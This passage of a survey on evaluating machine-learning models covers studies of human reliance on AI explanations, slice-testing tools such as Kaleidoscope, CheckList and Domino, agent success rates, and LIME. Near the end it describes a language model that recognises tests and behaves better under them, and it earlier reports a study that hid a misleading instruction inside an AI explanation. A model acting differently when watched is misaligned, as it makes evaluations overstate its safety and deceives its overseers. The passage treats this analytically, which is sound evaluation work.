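| Neighbours and editor | 0.67 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.24) | 0.17 |

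Participants accepted wrong labels slightly more often than correct ones when they saw the highlights. With the neighbours, they accepted about half of the wrong labels instead of nearly three quarters. They still accepted at least as many correct labels as before, so they had not just become more suspicious in general.

The recordings suggest why the highlights did so badly. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct answer and then persuaded themselves to accept the program's wrong one. One started to say that a beat was abnormal, saw that the program had labelled it normal, noticed a small main spike and a normal slope in the T wave, and classified it as normal. Highlights show which part of the trace influenced the program's classification, but not which feature of that part was responsible. One participant wondered whether the program was responding to the height of a highlighted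 section or its width.

Participants could check the program's label against the neighbours. The program labelled one supraventricular beat "normal" because most of its neighbours were normal. A participant noticed that the normal neighbours had a P wave, while the beat and its supraventricular neighbours didn't, and correctly overruled the program.

Participants who didn't accept a wrong label often wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding. Suresh and colleagues counted this as not agreeing. Wanting more information is a good outcome for a physician who can get it, but it doesn't show that the participant knew the right diagnosis.

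### How much weight the physician study can bear

Fourteen people is a small sample, and they differed a lot from one another. Suresh and colleagues reported no significance test. The neighbours raised the difference by 0.31, from −0.09 to 0.22. A rough calculation from the standard deviations, treating the four averages as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5 for this improvement.

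That interval accounts for variation between people but not between beats. With only four wrong labels per display, a single very convincing one could change the acceptance rate by up to 25 percentage points, as much as the whole drop from 0.73 to 0.48.

Participants also never saw the label on its own, so the study can't show whether the neighbours helped or the highlights and probability did harm. The editor always came last, when participants had more practice but may have been tired. The gap between 0.22 and 0.17 is also too small to interpret.

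One label in three was wrong, compared with 1.7% in the program's test data. The higher rate made the study practical, because at 1.7% a participant would have to judge about 235 beats to see four errors, which would take nearly six hours per display at the study's pace. But people who almost never see an error may stop looking for one, so the displays could work less well on a ward.

At the natural error rate, 1,000 ordinary beats would include 17 errors. If the same acceptance rates applied, the neighbours would reduce the accepted errors from about 12 to 8. Physicians would also decline about 295 correct labels, so nearly all the labels they declined would be right. They would probably accept far more of the typical normal beats that make up most real data, but doubting even a modest share of correct labels would take a lot of time.

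### Larger experiments

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with 1,626 people. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right and earned more for being accurate. Each condition had about 100 people.

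On every task, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone. For the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence score alone, even when a human expert had chosen or written the explanation.

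For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of both its right and wrong answers, which does little to widen the gap between the two acceptance rates. For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by five percentage points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could see those errors for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

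They also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain predictions, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

These results fit the poor performance of highlights in the physician study, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test neighbours, and examples may work differently. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) cite evidence that people are more likely to use an explanation to check an answer if the explanation is easy to take in, and suggest that whether it shows features or examples may also matter. Some explanations may do harm. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with a feature-based one and 70.9% when the system also predicted an outcome.

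The broadest summary of such work is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

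Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, an aid that doesn't help the online volunteers in most experiments may still help physicians.

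The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results on language models and other generative systems from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

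This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The finding is exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. It also doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors. If an explanation makes people accept more answers from an AI that is more accurate than they are, their accuracy will rise even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both meta-analyses pool measures of performance, so neither can show whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately.

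### People often don't read the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15 students. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, a difference of 14 percentage points. Looking only at these disagreements is a stricter test than measuring overall agreement, because it leaves out the cases where people had already chosen the AI's answer.

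Text explanations persuaded people, especially those with no experience of AI. These participants switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text changed their minds without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they weren't necessarily careless. In general, people took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them. They therefore pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the model make the same mistake, which is when they most need a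 warning.

In their 2026 paper, Spillner and colleagues found that making people decide first raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%. Explanations had no significant effect on those odds. An earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and others had found that deciding first protected people from bad advice. The two Spillner papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they probably share participants: the task and the sizes of two groups match. For these groups, the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance and wrote rules to generate explanations to fit them. Such explanations can't reveal a real flaw in a model's reasoning, so the experiment tests how people respond to plausible reasons more than whether good explanations help.

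Language models can produce plausible reasons for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study in a simulated decision-support setting, written explanations led even clinical experts to rely far too much on the advice. The explanations could help when the experts also saw a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an image that mattered to the model. An explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether it and the advice were both correct or both wrong. A sound explanation of a wrong answer, or a poor explanation of a right one, misleads people who judge the answer by its explanation.

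### Why substitute tasks mislead

Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so many researchers give people an easier task, such as guessing what the model will output. Guessing requires working out the prediction, f(x), while checking a single prediction requires deciding whether it matches the correct label, y. A person could guess every output correctly and still accept every wrong one. Similarly, one participant in the physician study correctly predicted how stretching a beat would change its neighbours but had the medical sign backwards.

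Guessing also forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when making a decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this matters. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

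In the first experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, other participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation to help. The guessers preferred and trusted the similar meals more. The people judging fat content themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals. A designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors, although the guessers happened to prefer the better one.

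Examples can expose an error, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photographs could see that the "similar" meals were a different food. This supports the idea behind the neighbour display, in a task where ordinary people can judge the comparison.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a think-aloud session, and concluded that thinking aloud may make people put in more effort than they normally would. The physicians in the heartbeat study thought aloud throughout, so they may have examined the neighbours more carefully than they would during a shift.

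Language models might now be able to replace human participants in these studies. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to act as a participant in a study of reliance. The model receives a case from census data, an AI's prediction, and the two nearest neighbours with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them. It must then give its own answer. Researchers could use this method to compare many displays at little expense. But the prompt includes the whole explanation, whereas people skip explanations, so researchers would need to check the simulated results against real participants before trusting them.

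Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, and they also want evidence that those decisions are useful. The physician study meets much of this standard despite its small size, because it recorded physicians' decisions to accept or reject a label. The next step would be to test whether those decisions led to more correct diagnoses.

### Explanations that people can check

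Fok theorizes that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most fail because they don't allow this. Knowing how the model reached its answer isn't enough. This would explain why the heartbeat highlights failed, since a physician can't confirm a diagnosis just by knowing that part of the trace influenced the program.

Mazes are a good test of the theory because a proposed route is easy to check. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes of different difficulty and an AI that suggested answers. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. In the easy and medium conditions, 6 of the AI's 30 test answers were wrong. The hard condition had half as many mazes because each took so long.

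The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hard condition and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy there. A likely reason is that checking whether a path crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a hard maze, while people can solve an easy maze almost as quickly themselves. Explanations should therefore help most with problems that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, such as mathematical problems with Lean proofs.

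No one can check today whether a student will drop out in two years, even with a list of the features behind the prediction. Fok thinks most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, which would limit what better explanation methods could achieve.

As an aid to judging a prediction, neighbours fall somewhere between a highlighted path and a list of features. A physician with medical knowledge can check whether the similar beats really look like the patient's and whether they share a relevant sign, such as a missing P wave. This check can support the label but not prove it. When the evidence lies in the surrounding beats, which none of the three displays showed, a display can at most prompt the physician to ask for the longer strip.

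## How to test a model's strengths and limitations

The hospital committee can take weeks to collect evidence before it decides whether to adopt the program. It can proceed in seven steps.

1. Fix the setting and the decision. The committee might be deciding whether the program can screen recordings on the cardiac ward, so that technicians read only the beats it labels abnormal.
2. Gather data from that setting, in this case recordings from the ward's own patients, with labels from cardiologists.
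3. Choose slices, such as each type of beat, each age group, patients with pacemakers and each model of recorder.
4. State the expected behaviour. For example, the program should catch 98% of ventricular beats, and its labels shouldn't change when a recording gets slightly noisier.
5. Run the tests, and give the number of cases and the margin of error with every result.
6. Read individual failures. Some will be the program's mistakes and some the cardiologists', and some traces won't contain enough information for anyone to get them right.
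7. Decide on use. The committee can adopt the program, limit it to some wards or tasks, ask the developers for changes, or reject it.

It helps to state the expected behaviour before running the tests, because people who have already seen a result of 91% can easily persuade themselves that 90% is enough. It also forces the committee to decide which mistakes matter most. On this ward, nobody would look again at a ventricular beat that the program labelled normal, while a normal beat labelled abnormal would only take up some of a technician's time. Research papers often skip this step. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) examined papers from leading computer vision and language conferences and concluded that their few standard methods implicitly treat different failures as equivalent and ignore the context of use.

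### Building a slice from a few examples

A hospital can easily form slices by age because its records include each patient's age, but many features that people care about aren't labeled in the data. *Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets people build slices from examples, without programming. The researchers tried it on comments from Reddit, a discussion site whose more than two million communities each have their own rules. Some ban diet advice or talk about guns, so a program that flags comments for removal may suit one community but not another.

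For each community they studied, they loaded 15,000 comments, 5,000 of which moderators had removed. The default model was Detoxify, which learned from Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. Users could switch to a second model, from the software library TweetNLP, which learned from tweets.

The first stage is *identification*, in which the user finds a few comments that express a concept. In the paper's main example, a user wants to know how the model handles insults to the moderators of r/news, a news community. A search for "mods" returns comments in three groups: long discussions, anti-Islamic insults and short hostile remarks. The user starts a set with the insults and hostile remarks and leaves out the long discussions.

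*Generalization* then expands this small set. A language model has already converted every comment into a list of numbers, and comments with similar meanings have similar lists. Kaleidoscope averages the lists of the selected comments and retrieves the comments closest to that average. The user adds the ones that fit and searches again with the new average. This finds comments that a search for "mods" would miss, such as complaints about censorship that never mention moderators. The user can stop when new results only repeat what the set already contains. If the results are off topic instead, the data probably contain few examples of the concept.

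After four or five rounds, the set has 187 comments. In the *testing* stage, the user specifies that the model should flag all of them. It flags 64 (34.2%) and misses about two-thirds of the insults.

Kaleidoscope also has tests that compare two sets of comments, or the same comments before and after an edit. The table describes each calculation in words, and "probability" means the model's probability that a comment should be removed.

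| Test | Calculation | Example of an expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Comments with the desired label, divided by all comments in the set | The model flags xenophobic attacks |
| Invariance between two sets | Average probability in one set minus average probability in the other, which should not differ significantly from zero | The model treats xenophobic and sexist attacks alike |
| Invariance under an edit | Average of each comment's probability before the edit minus its probability after, which should not differ significantly from zero | Adding "lol" to xenophobic attacks makes no difference |
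| Direction between two sets | Average probability in one set minus average probability in the other, which should differ significantly from zero in the stated direction | The model is more likely to flag xenophobic attacks than civil discussion |
| Direction under an edit | Average change in each comment's probability, which should differ significantly from zero in the stated direction | Adding an insult to civil comments raises the probability |

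Editing an input isolates one possible cause of a model's prediction but can produce an unrealistic case. For example, replacing "Jewish" with "Asian" in an anti-Semitic comment doesn't produce a typical anti-Asian comment. Comparing two sets of real comments avoids this problem but makes the cause harder to identify. If the comments in one set are much shorter, the model may be responding to their length.

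The invariance tests are unreliable with small samples, because a model passes when the difference isn't significant, and small samples rarely produce significant differences. If a model flags 60% of one set of comments and 40% of another, with 30 comments in each set, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.12) and the model passes. With 300 in each, the same difference is significant and the model fails. A safer method is to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, say five percentage points, and pass the model only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

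### What Reddit users and moderators found

Suresh and colleagues watched ten Reddit users and three moderators use Kaleidoscope for about an hour each. Participants worked with comments from a community they knew and imagined that the community was considering an automatic moderation model. They built sets of comments on subjects such as covert racism, self-promotion and piracy. Sets took 3 to 12 minutes to build and contained 122 comments on average.

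One participant found that the model flagged only 8% of comments about piracy but 98% of personal attacks. He doubted it would suit r/movies, where piracy is an important problem, but thought it might help in another community he moderated, where most removed comments are insults. A different moderator built a set of 85 comments that accused people of making up their stories. The model flagged almost two thirds of them, and the moderator was delighted because human moderators were catching fewer. The same score could have been a reason to reject the model in a community with better human moderation.

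Four participants also tested whether the model's output differed between sets of inputs or changed after they edited an input. One found that the model was 25.3% less likely to flag transphobic comments than homophobic ones, but replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic comments made no significant difference. Swapping the words alone would not have revealed the gap, which probably came from other differences between the two kinds of attack, such as their typical wording.

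Other edits exposed obvious defects. Adding "thanks for reading" to coded white supremacist comments lowered the probability by 21% for Detoxify but didn't change it for the TweetNLP model. Adding "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments raised it by 26.2% for Detoxify and 52.4% for the TweetNLP model. Neither model was better on both tests, so a moderator choosing between them would have to decide which defect mattered more.

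The study shows that people can reach specific, practical conclusions with the tool in an hour, but not that those conclusions are right, because Suresh and colleagues had no independent list of the models' weaknesses to check them against and no comparison group using another method. Participants often added whole clusters of comments after skimming them, so their sets probably included some that didn't belong. A score of 98% on personal attacks only measures how many attacks the model catches. A model that flagged every comment would score 100%, so the moderator also needs a set of comments that the model shouldn't flag.

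### Templates and query languages

Kaleidoscope's users can discover what belongs in a slice as they go along. Two older tools, CheckList and Errudite, require a definition first.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) based CheckList on the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at how it works. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are language abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with known answers, edits that shouldn't change the model's output, and edits that should change it in a known direction. Templates generate the cases by combining lists of words. For example, lists of negations, positive verbs and nouns produce "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences.

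CheckList tests the effect of edits more strictly than Kaleidoscope. It counts a failure whenever a prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so opposite changes can't cancel out. Kaleidoscope averages the changes, so if an edit raised the probability for half the comments and lowered it for the rest, the average change could be zero.

In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The services failed on 90% to 100% of sentences built from a template, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, a research model, failed on 85% of them, although it correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with negation in a standard benchmark. Both results can be correct because the benchmark contains many forms of negation and the template contains only one. A high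 failure rate on a template shows that the model lacks a particular ability, but not how often this will matter to users.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

They also gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults worth investigating, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from suggestions about what to test, though each group had only six people. The method also helped the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services, which found many unknown faults in a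 session of about five hours, despite having tested the service extensively before.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) lets users select real cases with a query language, such as every question longer than 20 words or every question whose answer is a person. It was meant to replace the usual practice of reading a few errors and sorting them by hand. In ten papers surveyed for the study, researchers had examined only 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Sorting by hand is also hard to reproduce. When several experts applied the same published description of an error type, the groups they formed ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

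A query can also retrieve the cases that the model got right, which people easily forget to check. Four of the ten experts in the Errudite study suspected that a question-answering model was easily distracted. For example, if the answer was a person, the model might pick the wrong person from the passage. The model was 79% accurate when the passage contained a possible distraction and 80% accurate on all questions whose answers were names, dates or similar items, so distractions made little difference to its accuracy overall. The errors alone seemed to support the suspicion, because Wu and colleagues found 192 of this kind, 5.7% of the total.

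They then replaced the wrongly chosen words in those 192 cases with a meaningless symbol. The model got 91 of the cases right, so distraction seems to have caused about half of these errors. Developers could use this to fix some individual mistakes, but they would be wrong to list distraction among the model's main weaknesses.

### The same rule, four failure rates

Suresh and colleagues used CheckList, Errudite and Kaleidoscope to test whether a moderation model would enforce a ban on political comments in r/funny, a community for jokes.

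| Tool | Source of the comments | Number of comments | Share the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Two groups of templates about politicians, political groups and issues | 30,600 and 8,800 | 99% and 86% |
| Errudite | Real comments that name a political figure | 124 | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope | Real comments found from a search for "Trump" and then by similarity | 272 | 66% |

The sets contain different kinds of comment, and the model handles some kinds better than others. The range of 33 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Even if the two smaller sets were random samples, their margins of error would be only about seven points for Errudite and six for Kaleidoscope.

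The template sentences are grammatical and uniform, and nobody knows how many real comments resemble them. Errudite's query returned some comments that had little to do with politics, such as "Donald Trump had a cameo? I must have missed it." The model was right not to flag these, but the test counted them as failures. Kaleidoscope's result depends on the comments used to start the set. If those were aggressive, the similar ones would be too, and a model that had learned to detect offensive language would flag more of them.

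Suresh and colleagues think the lower failure rate reflects how people in this community write about politics, perhaps with more insults than in the templates. That is plausible, but moderators had removed a third of the comments in the data, probably a much larger share than in ordinary traffic. The model may therefore miss more political comments in ordinary use than we would expect from the 66%.

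To estimate how often the model misses political comments, the moderators would have to draw comments at random, mark the political ones and count how many the model missed. This takes a large sample when political comments are rare. If 1% of comments were political, the moderators would have to read about 20,000 to find 200 political ones. The three tools can help find the kinds of comment a model misses with less work, but none of them gives an unbiased failure rate.

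All four results show that the model misses most political comments, so it can't enforce the ban alone. For a moderator who wants some help and would accept a model that catches a third of these comments, Kaleidoscope's result would favour adopting the model, but both CheckList results would favour rejecting it.

### Finding slices that nobody thought of

All these methods require the tester to start with an idea of what might go wrong. Interactive slicing helps the tester find such ideas in the data. *Zeno* (2023) describes a tool that shows cases next to charts of their features. When the user selects part of a chart, such as the quietest recordings, Zeno immediately displays the matching cases and the model's accuracy on them. The user can save the selection as a slice and test later versions of the model on it.

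One auditor used Zeno on a model that looks for breast lesions in mammograms. The model was 80% accurate, but the data contained hardly any information about the patients. The auditor added software that measures image features, on the advice of medical imaging researchers. Filtering by these features showed that the model was significantly worse on dense tissue, which is also harder for human radiologists. Many of the image patches turned out to show only background, so the overall accuracy was partly based on irrelevant patches.

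*Slice discovery* searches for weak slices automatically. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some had learned to look for the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without one, who may need help most urgently. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, an ordinary query can't find this slice. Domino searches for such slices in three steps.

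1. Convert the inputs and a collection of phrases into lists of numbers, so that an image has similar numbers to the words that describe it.
2. Group inputs that have similar numbers and also share a correct label and a pattern of predictions. This favours groups with many of the same errors.
3. Describe each group with the phrases closest to it.

To test Domino, a method for finding weak slices (subsets of data on which a model performs poorly), Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 combinations of data and model, each with a known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Because even Domino missed almost two thirds of the known weak slices, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has none.

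People can also misinterpret the slices these methods find. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where a model failed to recognise objects such as trains or broccoli. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on new photographs that fitted it was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for the object in general.

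With Domino's groups, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods deliberately select errors. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, and a method puts those 20 in one group. Someone who sees only that group would conclude that fences confuse the model, although it recognises 90% of such giraffes. The three people who looked at each group also often disagreed, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. A group found this way is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on new data that includes photographs the model gets right.

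Newer methods need more human input. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person checks whether selected cases belong to a suspected slice, and the method uses those answers to find the rest of the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that identifies named concepts in each input and bases its prediction on them. This helps distinguish errors in recognising a concept from errors on rare combinations of correctly recognised concepts. But someone has to label the concepts first, and the method can't describe a failure if the relevant concept isn't among them.

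### Test suites for language models

A language model's answer can be accurate but too long, or polite but based on the wrong policy, so testers have to define a good answer before they can count failures. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for this from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It is a different tool from the similarly named one built at MIT.

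A team first describes its application, such as a chatbot that answers questions about expense claims. Software then generates questions from imagined users with different backgrounds, languages and writing styles, including questions that the chatbot's documents can't answer. The team writes a rubric, or set of criteria, for grading the answers. People grade a sample of the answers, and then up to three language models grade the rest by majority vote. A language model can vote only if its grades agree well enough with the human ones. If no model qualifies, the software withholds the automatic score and prompts the team to have people review more answers.

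The default standard for agreement is low, since a language model only needs a macro F1 score above 0.5. The F1 score for each grade combines how often the model is right when it gives that grade with the share of answers deserving the grade that receive it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across all grades. With two equally common grades, tossing a coin scores about 0.5. A team should therefore raise the threshold for anything important, and Tan and colleagues encourage teams to choose their own.

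Four teams piloted the workflow for three weeks. People graded about 40 answers, or ten per application, which is too few to distinguish a good automatic grader from a mediocre one. Five of the six people who completed a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but the pilot didn't check whether the evaluations were correct. Users complained that too many of the generated questions were unlike what people would really ask, so the developers changed the mix of questions.

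The workflow has no universal pass mark. Tan and colleagues argue that the same score may be acceptable for a low-risk criterion and too low for a high-risk one. This seems right, and it means a score is hard to interpret without the questions and rubric used to produce it.

Other software searches for weaknesses directly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adapts its questions as it goes and groups the failures it finds into recurring types. It finds a much broader range of these types than fixed benchmarks do. Because it targets failures, it is suited to finding slices but not to estimating how often users will encounter them.

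Agents need additional tests because they can complete a new request while breaking something that used to work. In one task from *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), an agent has to add features to a drawing program. The tests check that the new features work, that old drawings still open correctly, and that existing menus still work. They record these failures separately, which is useful because a user will notice a missing feature at once but may not discover a damaged old one for weeks.

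### Uneven profiles

One success rate can hide large differences between types of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The table shows success by type of work, with the figures for technical questions and for building environments taken from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report on the same data.

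| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Broader categories differ less because they average out more of the variation between tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. The 43% would therefore badly mislead a team deciding whether to let agents write model-serving code.

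The mix of tasks affects the overall completion rate, just as the mix of heartbeats did. A team that gave these agents 80 monitoring tasks and 20 model-serving tasks could expect them to complete about 68%. With 20 monitoring tasks and 80 model-serving tasks, it could expect about 36%. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Reporting results separately for each type of work reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if researchers also choose easier or harder tasks within a type.

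Naam uses the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how long a task agents can handle. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and Naam thinks real work is much messier. That is a good reason for a company not to apply benchmark scores directly to its own work. But OpenAI's figures aren't a neutral measure of real work either, since they cover only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Another company would learn more by giving agents a random sample of its own tasks, and it would have to repeat the test often because the success rate doubled in seven months.

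### How testing can mislead

Tests cover only the slices that a person or an algorithm has chosen. The hospital committee might test every age group and every recorder but never think of patients who shiver after surgery, whose muscle activity disturbs the trace. A random sample of the ward's recordings would include some of them, so reading the errors in such a sample is useful even after testing all the planned slices. User complaints can also reveal missing slices. Customer service staff passed on such complaints in 12 of the 18 teams interviewed for *Zeno*, but engineers often struggled to reproduce the problem from a vague description.

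Small samples are a second problem, especially when testers divide the data into narrow slices. The moderator who was pleased that the model caught almost two thirds of false accusations had only 85 comments, so the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way. Even if the model had made no errors on a random sample of that size, its true error rate could still be about 3.5%, by the 3/n rule.

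Testing more slices creates more false alarms. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every slice, and a team tests 50 slices with 40 different cases in each. There is an 88% chance that at least one slice will appear to be 80% accurate or worse. If the team then adds training data for that slice and tests the retrained model on new cases, accuracy will probably return to about 90%, and the team may wrongly credit the added data. To avoid this, the team can use one part of the data to find suspicious slices and another to confirm them, or require stronger evidence for each slice as the number of slices grows.

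Test results also go out of date. All 18 practitioners in the *Zeno* interviews updated their models, and some depended on outside services that could change without warning. One team had to switch from Google's speech recognition to Amazon's because an update had stopped Google's from detecting filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed to detect. Zeno compares a model's performance on each slice of data across versions and marks the slices where it is getting significantly worse. Rerunning old tests will catch many changes in the model, but detecting changes in its users or patients requires new data.

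Finally, a language model may tell a test from real use, perhaps because the names are obviously invented or the situation is too tidy. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be better than its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real conversations but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises four tests out of five. It will break the rule in 1% of tests. Adding more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Testers can make recognition harder by building tests from real requests, and can compare the results with a random sample of conversations after release.

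## Using single cases to learn about the model, and knowledge of the model to judge a case

Evidence from judging one prediction can help in judging the whole model, and the reverse, but only under certain conditions. A physician who finds one wrong heartbeat label may wonder which other beats the program gets wrong, but one odd case shows little about the model until somebody finds out how common such cases are. Knowing which kinds of beats the program tends to get wrong can help the physician judge the next label, but only if the physician can tell that the beat on the screen is one of those kinds.

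### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME, the method by Ribeiro and colleagues that scores the parts of an input, works as follows.

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can understand. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies of the input with random parts removed, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls. Copies close to the original count most.
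4. Select a small number of parts, and find the weighted sum of them that best matches the model's outputs. The best match has the smallest total of weight × (model's output − sum)².
5. Show the user the selected parts and their scores.

Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. The probability falls to 0.8 if only the word "Posting" remains, 0.3 if only "belief" remains and 0.2 if neither does. The sum 0.2 + 0.6 × (Posting) + 0.1 × (belief), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, matches all four outputs, so LIME would give "Posting" a score of 0.6 and "belief" a score of 0.1.

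A sum like this can't properly describe a model that responds only when two words occur together. The choice of parts matters too. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal that the tint is responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features per prediction, so they knew which features it should find. LIME found more than 90% of them.

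### Choosing which explanations to read

People don't have time to read an explanation for every case, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), a method for choosing a few explanations that together cover the model's important features.

It first explains many cases and gives each feature j an importance of

I(j) = √(sum over all cases of the size of feature j's score).

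The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with the case that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most, until it has as many cases as the user is willing to read. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that number of cases.

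For example, suppose the explanations of posts 1 and 2 both contain "Posting" and "Host", the explanation of post 3 contains "Posting" and "church", and every score is 1. The importances are √3 (1.73) for "Posting", √2 (1.41) for "Host" and 1 for "church". SP-LIME picks post 1 first, with a coverage of 3.15. Post 2 would add no coverage, so it picks post 3 next.

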